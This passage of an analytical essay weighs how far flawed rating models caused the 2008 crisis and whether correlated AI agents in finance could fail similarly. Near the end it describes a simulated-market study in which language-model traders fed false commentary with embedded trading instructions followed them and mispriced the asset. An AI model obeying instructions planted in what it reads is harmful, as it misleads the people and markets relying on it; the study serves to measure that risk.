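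Banks lost money on these products too, but an interviewee told MacKenzie and Spears in 2010 that people typically spoke of losing a billion dollars. A loss of that size doesn't make a global bank fail. MacKenzie and Spears think that takes something like $20 billion to $50 billion, and losses on that scale came from ABS CDOs.

So the copula family of models can fail badly without causing a crisis. The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether the first losses or their amplification mattered more, because corporate CDOs had much smaller first losses than ABS CDOs and also did less to make lenders doubt whole banks. Bear Stearns is better evidence that a firm can fail without enormous CDO losses if its lenders are frightened enough.

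### Whether correct ratings would have prevented the crisis

The United States had banking crises in 1873, 1893, 1907 and the 1930s, and another that began in the 1980s. GAO reports that the 2008 crisis followed a familiar course, with a boom in asset prices and too much borrowing. It lists faulty assumptions in the rating models as one of six factors that may have created the conditions for it, along with securitization, careless business decisions, weak regulation, government support for home ownership and low interest rates. Atkinson and colleagues give a similar list. On this evidence, a serious crisis could have happened without bad ratings, but we don't know how bad this one would have been without them.

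How much of the damage the models caused depends largely on what counts as a "correct" model. If the agencies had changed only the correlation between BBB tranches, and set it high enough, CDOs built mainly from these tranches would have been unprofitable. CDOs were buying about nine in ten BBB subprime bonds, so most of those bonds would have needed other buyers.

Subprime lending might have continued even if investors had demanded more interest on the riskier slices. The BBB slices made up 3% or less of a typical pool of loans, so if their buyers had demanded 5 percentage points more interest, the cost of funding the whole pool would have risen by no more than 0.15 points. If every slice below AAA, about 20% of the pool, had needed 2 points more, the cost would have risen by 0.4 points. Many borrowers would have paid that while house prices were rising. Keeping the investors whom CDOs displaced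 might have restrained lending more than higher interest rates, because those investors used to inspect the loans and refuse bad ones.

Correct correlations would have changed both who held the risk and the amount of risk. Between 1998 and 2007, lenders issued $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds. Through credit default swaps, CDOs turned these into $140 billion of assets, so investors could lose more on the bonds than anyone had originally lent. Cordell and colleagues counted 5,496 such bonds, which appeared 36,901 times in CDOs. Without this market, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG would have escaped most of the $115 billion in losses. Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender, would have been in trouble anyway.

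CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 account for 90% of the write-downs that Cordell and colleagues estimate. If the agencies had fixed their assumptions even as late as the end of 2004, they would have prevented most of the losses on CDOs.

If the agencies had also given a realistic probability to a nationwide fall in house prices, the AAA slices of ordinary mortgage pools would have shrunk as well, subprime loans would have been noticeably more expensive, and the boom would probably have ended sooner. But the agencies would have needed a better housing forecast than most banks, economists and regulators had, which is a lot to expect of a rating model.

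Economists disagree about how much even this would have helped, because they disagree about what made the recession so deep. In *The Real Effects of the Financial Crisis* (2018), Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the crisis, compared measures of financial panic with measures of the housing bust and found that the panic explained more of the fall in output. This suggests that the ratings were important, since doubts about supposedly safe securities helped start the panic. In *House of Debt* (2014), Atif Mian and Amir Sufi put more weight on household debt. They argue that heavily indebted families cut spending when their homes lost value, and that rescuing the banks could not fix this.

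GAO's figures make the second view plausible. American households lost about $9.1 trillion of home equity between 2005 and 2011, and no CDO rating could have preserved that wealth once house prices fell, though more cautious ratings might have kept prices from rising so high. If Mian and Sufi are right, the models did harm mainly by making the original lending easier, and the small changes in funding costs calculated above suggest that this effect was limited.

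### Whether bad ratings alone could have cost trillions

Without the debt and the runs, the same ratings would almost certainly have caused far less damage. If pension funds with no debt had bought every ABS CDO, they would have lost at most $420 billion, perhaps much less after removing double counting, and pensioners would have been poorer. But no one could have run on the funds, and the funds would not have had to dump other assets.

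The crash in technology shares in 2000 and 2001 is a fair comparison with 2008. Investors lost trillions of dollars, but the studies GAO reviewed don't count the crash as a banking crisis, because it didn't severely strain the financial system. A mild recession followed. Most owners had bought their shares with their own money, and few of those who borrowed were banks.

The models were still partly responsible, because the debt was partly a result of the ratings. Banks could fund AAA tranches almost entirely with borrowed money because regulators and lenders accepted the grade. A UBS desk could not have built up $50 billion of BBB bonds on the same terms. Correct ratings would have reduced both the initial loss and some of the borrowing that multiplied it.

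### A fair share of the cost

When the effects of two causes multiply, their shares of the damage don't add up to 100%. Suppose the first loss was $0.4 trillion and fragile funding multiplied it by 15, for a total of $6 trillion, near the middle of the adjusted Dallas range. Suppose also that correct ratings would have halved the first loss.

| Total cost | Ratings correct | Ratings wrong |
|---|---|---|
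| Sturdy funding | $0.2 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Fragile funding | $3 trillion | $6 trillion |

Correct ratings alone would have prevented $3 trillion in losses, and stable funding alone would have prevented $5.6 trillion. These add up to $8.6 trillion, more than the crisis cost, because either change would have prevented some of the same losses. The $3 trillion therefore can't be blamed entirely on the models.

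One way to divide the losses between the models and fragile funding is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Bad ratings add $0.2 trillion to the losses when funding is sturdy and $3 trillion when it is fragile, so the rule attributes the average, $1.6 trillion, to the models. The same method attributes $4.2 trillion to fragile funding. The remaining $0.2 trillion would have been lost in any case.

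The result depends on how much of the first loss correct ratings would have prevented, which nobody can measure.

| Share of the first loss that correct ratings would have prevented | Saving from correct ratings alone | Models' share under the Shapley rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 25% | $1.5 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 50% | $3 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 75% | $4.5 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

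A figure between 25% and 50% seems most defensible. Ratings on ABS CDOs were badly wrong, and the largest banks lost enormous sums on them, but the housing bust would have hurt lenders whatever the agencies did. That range would put the models' share at about $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion, or roughly an eighth to a quarter of the US cost.

The calculation assumes that halving the first loss halves the damage, but panics may not work like that. If correct ratings had kept losses below the point at which lenders ran, they could have prevented nearly all of the $6 trillion in damage. If any serious doubt about mortgages would have set off the run, as the fate of Bear Stearns might suggest, correct ratings would have prevented much less. The figures also cover only the United States. Atkinson and colleagues think the loss to the rest of the world was probably as large or larger, which could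 double the damage attributed to the models.

Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form. The models' errors plausibly added a trillion dollars or more to the cost of the crisis, but only because banks had borrowed so much, for such short periods, against securities that the models made look safe. This estimate covers the models as people used them, including inputs that people chose badly or left uncorrected for business reasons. The part due to honest error alone is smaller and could well be below a trillion dollars.

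## Whether human incentives put the case in a different class

Even if bad models added a trillion dollars to the cost of the 2008 crisis, a defender of the boundedness claim can reply that people's incentives were to blame, so the crisis is not evidence of how bad a program's mistake can be.

### The Commission's verdict

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 findings support the reply. The Commission blamed people and not "computer models gone haywire", called the crisis avoidable, and named people who could have acted differently. It thought only the Federal Reserve had the power to set prudent mortgage lending standards, which the Fed could have done. Executives at the mortgage lender Countrywide recognized that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences" and kept making them. Financial firms checked samples of the loans they were buying, found that a significant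 share broke the lenders' own standards, and sold securities built on them anyway.

A model that has "gone haywire" has stopped working as designed. CDO Evaluator did what Standard & Poor's designed it to do, but its assumptions were wrong. So when the Commission denied that models gone haywire had caused the crisis, it was denying something that a careful supporter of the argument from 2008 doesn't claim. The Commission also wrote that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies, and it listed "flawed computer models" among the forces behind the breakdown at Moody's, along with pressure from issuers and the drive for market share.

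The Commission called it simplistic to blame the crisis on greed and hubris, and said that a few bad actors could not have caused a crisis of this size. Citigroup's chief executive told it that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". That was poor management, but he was also relying on the rating.

The verdict came from the Commission's Democratic majority, and the Republican minority released two dissenting reports on the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*.

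### Perrow's refusal to call it an accident

Charles Perrow, the sociologist behind normal accident theory, argued that people were to blame for the financial crisis, although he was known for arguing the opposite about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

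*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry Perrow wrote before the crisis, bases the theory on two properties of a system. Interactions are complex when a failure in one part can combine with a failure elsewhere in ways that nobody planned for. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a failure can spread by routes that operators don't expect, which can't happen on an assembly line. Coupling is tight when there is too little slack to pause the process or find a substitute. Nobody can isolate the failed part of a dam, for example, whereas a university can replace an absent teacher.

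| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines | Universities |

Perrow calls some accidents normal, meaning inevitable but not necessarily common. They happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, which he places in the top right corner of his chart. At Three Mile Island, four things failed together. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. But the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

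Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, refused to apply this theory to the financial crisis. He agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but argued that the cause was the behaviour of "key agents who were aware of the great risks" to their firms, their clients and society. He also argued that bankers were not victims of the beliefs of their time, because financial elites had crafted those beliefs to serve their own ends and knew that the results could hurt others.

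Perrow's standard for a normal accident is very strict, however. In the purest case, nobody is under pressure to produce more and "no one did anything seriously wrong". By that standard he also excluded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Other writers are less strict. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) says that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined. Even if Chernobyl is excluded, it is still evidence of how much damage a reactor can do. Perrow's distinction is mainly about remedies. Better conduct can prevent accidents caused by avoidable mistakes, but if accidents are inevitable, society should redesign the system or give it up.

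Perrow's claim about what the elites knew is harder to assess, and he calls his own evidence anecdotal. It covers a decade of deregulation, the conduct of officials and firms, and the many warnings they received. The bank chiefs who kept their shares until the shares were nearly worthless evidently didn't expect ruin, though they may have known that they were taking large risks with other people's money. Even if Perrow is right about the elites, the investors and risk controllers who trusted the ratings did not all share that knowledge.

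Perrow concedes that complexity and coupling made the losses larger, writing that they "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive". The word "only" may be fair when assigning blame, but the extent of the consequences is central to how much damage an error can do. According to Harford (2011), in *What we can learn from a nuclear reactor*, Perrow was also convinced that bankers and their regulators should have been paying attention to safety engineering.

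### The scholars who call it a normal accident

Two other chapters in the book that contains Perrow's essay apply his theory to the crisis. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, treat the unusually high number of mortgage defaults as the failure of one component. Low interest rates and a government policy of encouraging loans to weaker borrowers created the conditions for this failure, which then triggered interactions that neither bankers nor officials were equipped to control.

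In *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, Guillén and Suárez (2010) argue that the financial system had become more complex because banks had grown into huge groups with specialized units, often in London, far from head office. Quants built the products and the models that priced them, other managers decided how many billions to put into each, and nobody understood the whole. Firms that copied a new product often understood its risks less well than the firm that had invented it. Guillén and Suárez include the Gaussian copula among the techniques that added to the complexity.

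Coupling had become tighter mainly because of debt. At Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley, assets were more than 30 times equity, so a fall of about 3% in their value could wipe out the owners' money. The new securities were also mostly made to order and traded privately, which made them hard to sell quickly. Guillén and Suárez think that even such a complex system might have survived the housing bust if firms had borrowed less and there had been a central market for these products. They would therefore let banks keep inventing complicated products but force them to reduce their debts.

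These accounts are closer to Perrow's than the titles suggest. Guillén and Suárez devote pages to bonuses, conflicts of interest and fees that bankers earned without bearing the risk, and mention that bankers exploited loopholes in the agencies' computer models. Palmer and Maher also discuss wrongdoing, but *Organizational Crime*, a UC Davis article about their research, gives their general view that much wrongdoing comes from "mindless, mundane processes" such as rules and hierarchy. That is a fairly good description of a CDO analyst who applied the corporate method to mortgage bonds, but not of the executives at Countrywide.

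Perrow's earlier writing gives incentives a larger role than his 2010 essay does. In the encyclopedia entry, he says that pressure to produce causes more small failures, which then have more chances to combine. He praises the political scientist Scott Sagan for showing, in a study of the US nuclear arsenal, that group interests made training ineffective and kept people from learning from accidents. He also describes a reinsurance company that found it could earn more by trading the currencies in which it collected premiums than from insurance. It then cut back on inspecting properties and encouraged its inspectors to sign up risky ones, and the public suffered more fires and explosions. Mortgage lenders who earned their money by selling loans had much the same reason to stop checking borrowers.

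Perrow is right by his own strict standard, since there was plenty of pressure and serious wrongdoing in 2008. But the incentives had their effect through the system's complexity and debt, so blaming either the incentives or the system's structure doesn't rule out the other as a cause.

### Accident, misuse or structure

Writers on AI risk have a similar dispute about categories. Many divide harm from AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes people's situation and how that situation affects what they do with the technology. One example is the European railway system of 1914. On one account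 of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but they may have helped cause the war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural causes by imagining that one agent had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made the harm much less likely, the older categories work well enough. If the risk would have stayed about the same, its cause is structural. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Root (2011) compares the crisis to a sandpile avalanche, whose size is unrelated to the grain that started it.

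The test gives different answers for 2008 depending on whose behaviour changes.

| Change | Likely effect on the crisis |
|---|---|
| One bank stops building CDOs from the riskiest bonds of each grade | Little, because its competitors would build them |
| One rating agency assumes much higher correlations | Probably little, because issuers could go to another agency |
| All the agencies assume much higher correlations by the end of 2004 | Large, because most of the CDO losses would not have happened |
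| The Federal Reserve sets strict standards for mortgages | Large, if the Commission is right |

The crisis was structural from the point of view of any one bank, and probably of any one agency. But if the Commission is right, the Federal Reserve could by itself have prevented much of the damage, and the crisis was not purely structural. The Commission's verdict therefore fits the structural account less well than a defender of the boundedness claim might want.

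Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, use a similar test to define structural harm. They count a harm as structural if it arises from the dynamics among several people, organizations or AI systems, and if changing one person's conduct or one AI system would not have prevented it. They attribute structural risk mainly to incentives and culture, and mistakes mainly to the complexity of the world. That seems to support moving 2008 out of the class of mistakes.

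Reclassifying the crisis as a structural risk doesn't make large losses any less likely, though. Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures. They call structural risks a much bigger category and leave them out of the paper partly because an AI developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. They don't say that structural harms are small or unlikely. The defender has therefore put a very large loss in a category that, unlike the original one, comes with no reassurance.

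*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Grey and Segerie, uses 2008 to illustrate what it calls systemic risk, which is close to structural risk. It attributes the crisis to many institutions "making individually reasonable choices" that together threatened the financial system. Perrow and the Commission would both dispute the word "reasonable". Hunting for the riskiest bonds that could still pass a rating test was profitable, but that didn't make it reasonable. The systemic explanation still works if the choices were cynical, because cynical choices can combine to do just as much harm.

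Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to dividing existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. "Accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable and excuses the people who should have foreseen it, while "misuse" implies malicious intent. Krueger thinks most of the danger comes from people who don't want a disaster but will accept some risk of one for a large personal benefit. Many people in the mortgage business fit that description.

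In the comments, Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like a way of saying that nobody in particular was at fault than "accident" did. Krueger called this a good point but worried that calling something an accident makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful.

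Shah's example also answers part of the objection about incentives. An automation error requires only that nobody intended the harm, so a person can be to blame for one. Krueger would define the term more narrowly, since he holds that a known side effect is not an accident. His rule would exclude harm that bankers foresaw and accepted, but not the losses of people who believed the ratings.

### What else the exclusion would remove

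If incentives disqualify the 2008 crisis, they must also disqualify other cases, such as the fatal Uber self-driving car crash in early 2018 that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

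If bad incentives disqualified a case as automation error, the category would exclude both the Uber crash and the crashes of the 737 MAX, which Boeing had hurried to market to compete with Airbus. It would also exclude most other famous software disasters, because companies and governments build large systems to deadlines and budgets, and somebody usually stands to gain from skipping a check.

The rule would also remove large errors more often than small ones, because investigators look harder at large ones. Perrow complains that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, while nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Suppose there have been 1,000 automation errors, 10 of them large, and commercial pressure played a part in 60% of them, regardless of size. Every large error gets a full inquiry, but only one small error in 20 does. If only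 a full inquiry reveals the pressure, the rule would remove 6 of the 10 large errors but only about 30 of the 990 small ones.

The inquiries will find pressure in 6 of the 10 large errors and in about 30 of the 990 small ones. If an analyst removes those cases, 4 large errors and about 960 small ones remain. The share of large errors falls from 1% to about 0.4%, although pressure had no effect on size in this example. A stricter search for motives in the famous cases could reduce that share to zero.

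If a defender avoids this by counting the Uber and Boeing cases as automation error despite the pressure behind them, then the 2008 crisis counts too, at least for the part of the loss that the models caused.

### When leaving a case out is fair

Some exclusions are reasonable. An engineer estimating how much damage faulty wiring does should leave out arson, because an arsonist can choose the time and place that will do the most damage. But the engineer should include fires in buildings whose owners hired a cheap electrician, since cheap electricians are one reason wiring is faulty.

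Human incentives matter here because they affect the size of the loss. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be unlikely mainly because no adversary is looking for gaps in the defences. In the CDO business, people were looking for gaps to make a profit rather than to cause harm, but the effect on the ratings was similar. It would be fair, then, to claim that harm from mistakes is bounded only for systems that nobody can profit from fooling. This rule can be applied before anything goes wrong. It would cover a program that controls a water pump, but not one that approves loans, screens job applicants or prices insurance. The limited claim may well be true, but it leaves out a large part of the economy.

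Debt can also justify excluding the 2008 crisis as evidence, depending on where the next system will run and regardless of whether the bankers are greedy. The crisis is poor evidence about a faulty diagnostic program in a hospital, where a wrong answer won't make lenders demand their money back overnight, but much better evidence about a faulty risk model at a bank that depends on overnight loans.

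Surroundings also affect how much harm ordinary industrial accidents do. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, because other conditions were missing, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning. Disasters like Bhopal are rare partly because they need those conditions, but the gas leak there was still a chemical accident.

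Excluding a case only because people made the loss large is a mistake. Every big automation error gets big because people relied on the system, connected it to other things or failed to stop it. If that is enough to exclude a case, no case can ever count against the boundedness claim. If a faulty program blacked out half a continent, a defender of the claim could call the blackout an institutional failure because the utilities had saved money on backup equipment. The claim would then be true by definition and would give no information about how much damage the next faulty program might do.

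One way to check for this is to ask the defender to describe, in advance, a trillion-dollar loss that would count as an automation error. If the defender can describe one, the remaining question is whether 2008 resembles it. If the defender would blame somebody in every imaginable case, the claim is empty, because no evidence could count against it.

### The narrower claim that survives

The remaining claim is that automation errors stay small unless people or institutions scale them up. The evidence from finance fits this fairly well. The coding error at Moody's and the copula's failure in May 2005 did fairly little damage. The ratings of ABS CDOs did far more, after regulators had written ratings into capital rules, CDO builders had learned to exploit them, and banks had borrowed heavily against the resulting securities.

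The claim is useful only if people can tell whether an error is being scaled up before it does its damage. In 2006 this was only partly possible. The capital rules were public, and people in the market could see that CDOs were buying most of the BBB bonds. But the Commission notes that firms kept much of their borrowing and many of their derivatives out of view, and Guillén and Suárez write that no single regulator could see all of a large firm's business. A supervisor who accepted the narrower claim could have seen cause for concern but could not have told how large the losses might be.

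The same condition applies outside credit ratings. Min and Borch (2021), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drew on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm. They argue that automated markets are prone to large accidents because they combine tight coupling with complex interactions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues, more speculatively, that many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse. In both accounts, the size of the damage depends heavily on the state of the system around the error.

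Bianchi and colleagues point out that nuclear reactors are hard to obtain, whereas anyone can download the code for many AI models, so the possible points of failure are spread around the world. They add that a faster model with the same error rate makes more errors in the same time. They suggest keeping coupling loose, for example by having a self-driving car ask its user to confirm an operation before carrying it out. That would slow the spread of an error if users read the request before confirming.

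But companies automate a task to do it more often and more cheaply, and a firm that sells a program wants as many customers as possible to rely on it, so a successful program is normally used on a larger scale. The narrower claim is therefore most reassuring about programs that few people use, or whose answers people check before acting on them. It doesn't show that the damage would be limited if a whole industry had adopted the program.

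## Whether AI systems that share a model could fail in the same way

The rating error behind the 2008 crisis did so much damage because most of the industry used similar models, a great deal of money depended on the results, CDO builders exploited the models' flaws, and debt and runs multiplied the initial losses. The same conditions could hold for AI agents that place orders or move money.

The first condition already largely holds, because a few companies supply most of the models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures that put one provider's share of worldwide chatbot use at 80.5% in September 2026, and three providers' combined share of business spending on model access at 88%. Two banks that build trading agents on the same model may give them different data and instructions, but the agents will share whatever faults the model has.

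The amount of money that depends on these models is growing. In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) said that banks and asset managers increasingly used AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The ECB added that the technology could expose firms to the same risks even if they used it for different tasks. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. That figure includes people who only ask a chatbot for an opinion, so it is weak evidence of how many let an agent trade for them.

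### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose n agents each estimate the value of a bond. Their errors have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but does nothing to the first.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average, 10 agents | Variance of the average, 1,000 agents | Independent agents that would do as well as the 1,000 |
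|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1σ² | 0.001σ² | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.37σ² | 0.3007σ² | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.73σ² | 0.7003σ² | 1.4 |

How much this matters depends on the true value of ρ. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured it for language models that answered 50 forecasting questions. The errors of two agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.679, so ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. For agents on different models, the correlation was 0.396, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A market of ten agents on one model got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% a single agent got.

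*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and another acts as chief investment officer. It warns that if all the agents run on one language model, the apparent diversification could turn into "a single hidden bet". Its main remedies are to use several companies' models and to add conventional programs. If the correlation of about 0.4 from the forecasting questions also applies to portfolios, using several models would help but leave a large part of the error in place.

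### From one firm's model risk to a whole population's

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives the most general treatment. It adapts the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the money lost and the amount owed. For an AI agent, it multiplies the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach. If the chance of a harmful action is h at each step, the chance of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful action per step has a 63% chance of at least one in 10,000 steps.

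A firm can manage this risk by testing its agent and limiting what the agent may do. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, argue that managing the risk firm by firm misses the main danger when many firms use the same model. They divide the harm from each agent into a part specific to that agent and a part that comes from a shared shock, such as a bad update to the model. The agent-specific parts average out over a large population, but the shared part affects all the agents at once.

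In the paper's numerical example, the shared shock has a 3% chance of happening and causes each agent one unit of harm. Each agent's own harm averages 0.15 units, so the expected harm per agent is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The expected shortfall is the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. In a very large population, the shock occurs in three fifths of those cases, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, more than four times the expected harm. Adding agents does not bring it below 0.75, and in a simulation with 2,048 agents it was 0.752. Without the shared shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as agents were added.

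Nagaraj and Lee point out that this is the counterpart of Vasicek's result for loans, on which the CDO ratings relied. Vasicek's formula was correct in 2008, and the ratings failed mainly because of the numbers people put into it. Similarly, the theorem proves that a shared fault cannot be diversified away, but the size of the danger depends on how likely the shared shock is and how much harm it would do. Nagaraj and Lee chose those figures for illustration, and they call estimating them the central open problem.

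Another theorem covers agents that share no model but react to one another. Suppose each agent's harm includes a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others. The average then rises from 0.15 to 0.15/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress, average harm is 0.167 and 0.375 respectively. If stress occurs in 3% of cases, the overall average is 0.173 and the expected shortfall is 0.292. Using different models would not remove this risk, but separating agents into groups that do not react to each other would reduce it. Nobody has yet shown that AI agents copy each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee suggest an experiment to find out.

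### Simulated markets with AI traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put language models into a simulated market. They first gave seven models, from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the same 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between price and true value, and compared what was left. More capable models resembled each other more. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model.

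The link with capability is suggestive at best. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent.

In the simulated market, agents traded one asset for 100 rounds. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each simulation used a single AI model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash) alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers varied the share of AI traders and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

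When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. In markets with only AI traders, the tracking error was between about 1.3 and 2.1.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round. These were either a mixture of harmless generalities or eight false claims that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high, each with an instruction to trade on a lower figure. With the false claims, the tracking error in all-AI markets was five to seven times that of a market of purely random traders.

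| Model | Orders that moved the price towards the true value, harmless commentary | The same, false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

This does resemble 2008, when ratings were also a shared source of information, useful in ordinary times, and investors who trusted them made the same mistake. But the test was harsh. The commentary was unanimous and constant, and it included an instruction, so the result partly measures whether agents follow orders in their news feed. The market also consisted entirely of AI agents, with no one who ignored the commentary and could profit by buying what the agents sold too cheaply. If someone planted such commentary on purpose, the harm would count as misuse, which the boundedness claim does not cover, but a mistaken news report published in good faith that had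 the same effect would count as a cause of automation error.

The experiment also shows that agents can fail together for reasons other than a shared model. Agents on different models would probably have gone wrong too, because they would all have read the same commentary.

### Different models or different rules

Kohli's simulation casts more doubt on the idea that using different models would solve the problem. In it, AI agents manage money for ordinary investors. Each agent forms a view of 20 US shares, chooses a portfolio, checks the risk and trades. Kohli based the share movements on 33 years of real returns. With providers as concentrated as they are today, the agents' views were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients the agents served. Even an equal spread across many providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

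Yet spreading the agents across more providers changed the worst episodes of market-wide selling by just 0.2%. A combination of three measures reduced those episodes by 63%: varying the automatic rules that cut risk, spreading trades over several days and capping the agents' share of trading. The agents' shared opinions mostly moved money between stocks, while the automatic rules made many agents cut their holdings of all stocks at the same time when prices became more volatile, much as VaR limits can force banks to sell. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

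This is good evidence that a choice of providers is not a complete remedy, at least for this kind of selling. It is weaker evidence about a repeat of 2008, when the shared error was about a whole class of securities rather than the relative merits of individual shares. Kohli found that concentration does matter in a case closer to 2008, where a single provider's model is compromised. The damage was about 5.7 times as large at today's concentration as in a market with many providers.

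### A faster run

Neither simulation includes banks that depend on overnight loans, which did much of the damage in 2008. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to study runs. In its model, each trader either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c and pays b only if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run reaches θ, the strength of the financial system.

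Each trader sees θ with a small error and has to guess what the others will do. A trader on the borderline considers every share of runners from none to all equally likely. If the system's strength is θ*, the chance of no crisis is also θ*, and staying is worth bθ* − c on average. The trader is indifferent when that equals zero, which gives θ* = c/b. Traders run on a system weaker than θ* but not on a stronger one.

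AI enters as speed. Suppose people who try to run get out in time only with probability p, while AI agents always do. If AI agents make up a share μ of the traders, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

For example, suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 with no AI agents, 0.40 when half the traders are AI agents, and 0.50 when all of them are. A system with a strength of 0.35 would be safe if all the traders were people but would collapse if half were AI agents, even though its finances were no worse.

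The paper describes two mechanisms besides speed. Better information does not change the threshold, but it makes runs more complete because traders who see θ almost exactly all switch from staying to running at the same point. Shared information can create situations in which a run may or may not happen, depending on what traders expect of each other. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make markets calmer from day to day but extreme events worse, and that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. The timing is their judgement, since the model does not measure how long a crisis takes. Nobody in the model makes a mistake. It describes how AI could amplify a loss, whatever caused that loss.

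Supervisors have similar worries. On 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Barr also mentioned traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, and that the Bank warned they could amplify volatility and shortages of cash. Both warnings concern what could happen as firms use agents more widely.

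### Evidence from real markets

The clearest real cases involve older, much simpler programs. Before the crash of October 1987, investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion under portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares as prices fell. In August 2007, computer-driven funds with similar holdings, including the Goldman Sachs fund that Viniar had to explain, sold at the same time. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms helped to briefly wipe out nearly $1 trillion of market value. These episodes show that programs with similar rules can fail together. None of them led to a long recession by itself, which fits the view that a crisis on the scale of 2008 also needs fragile debt.

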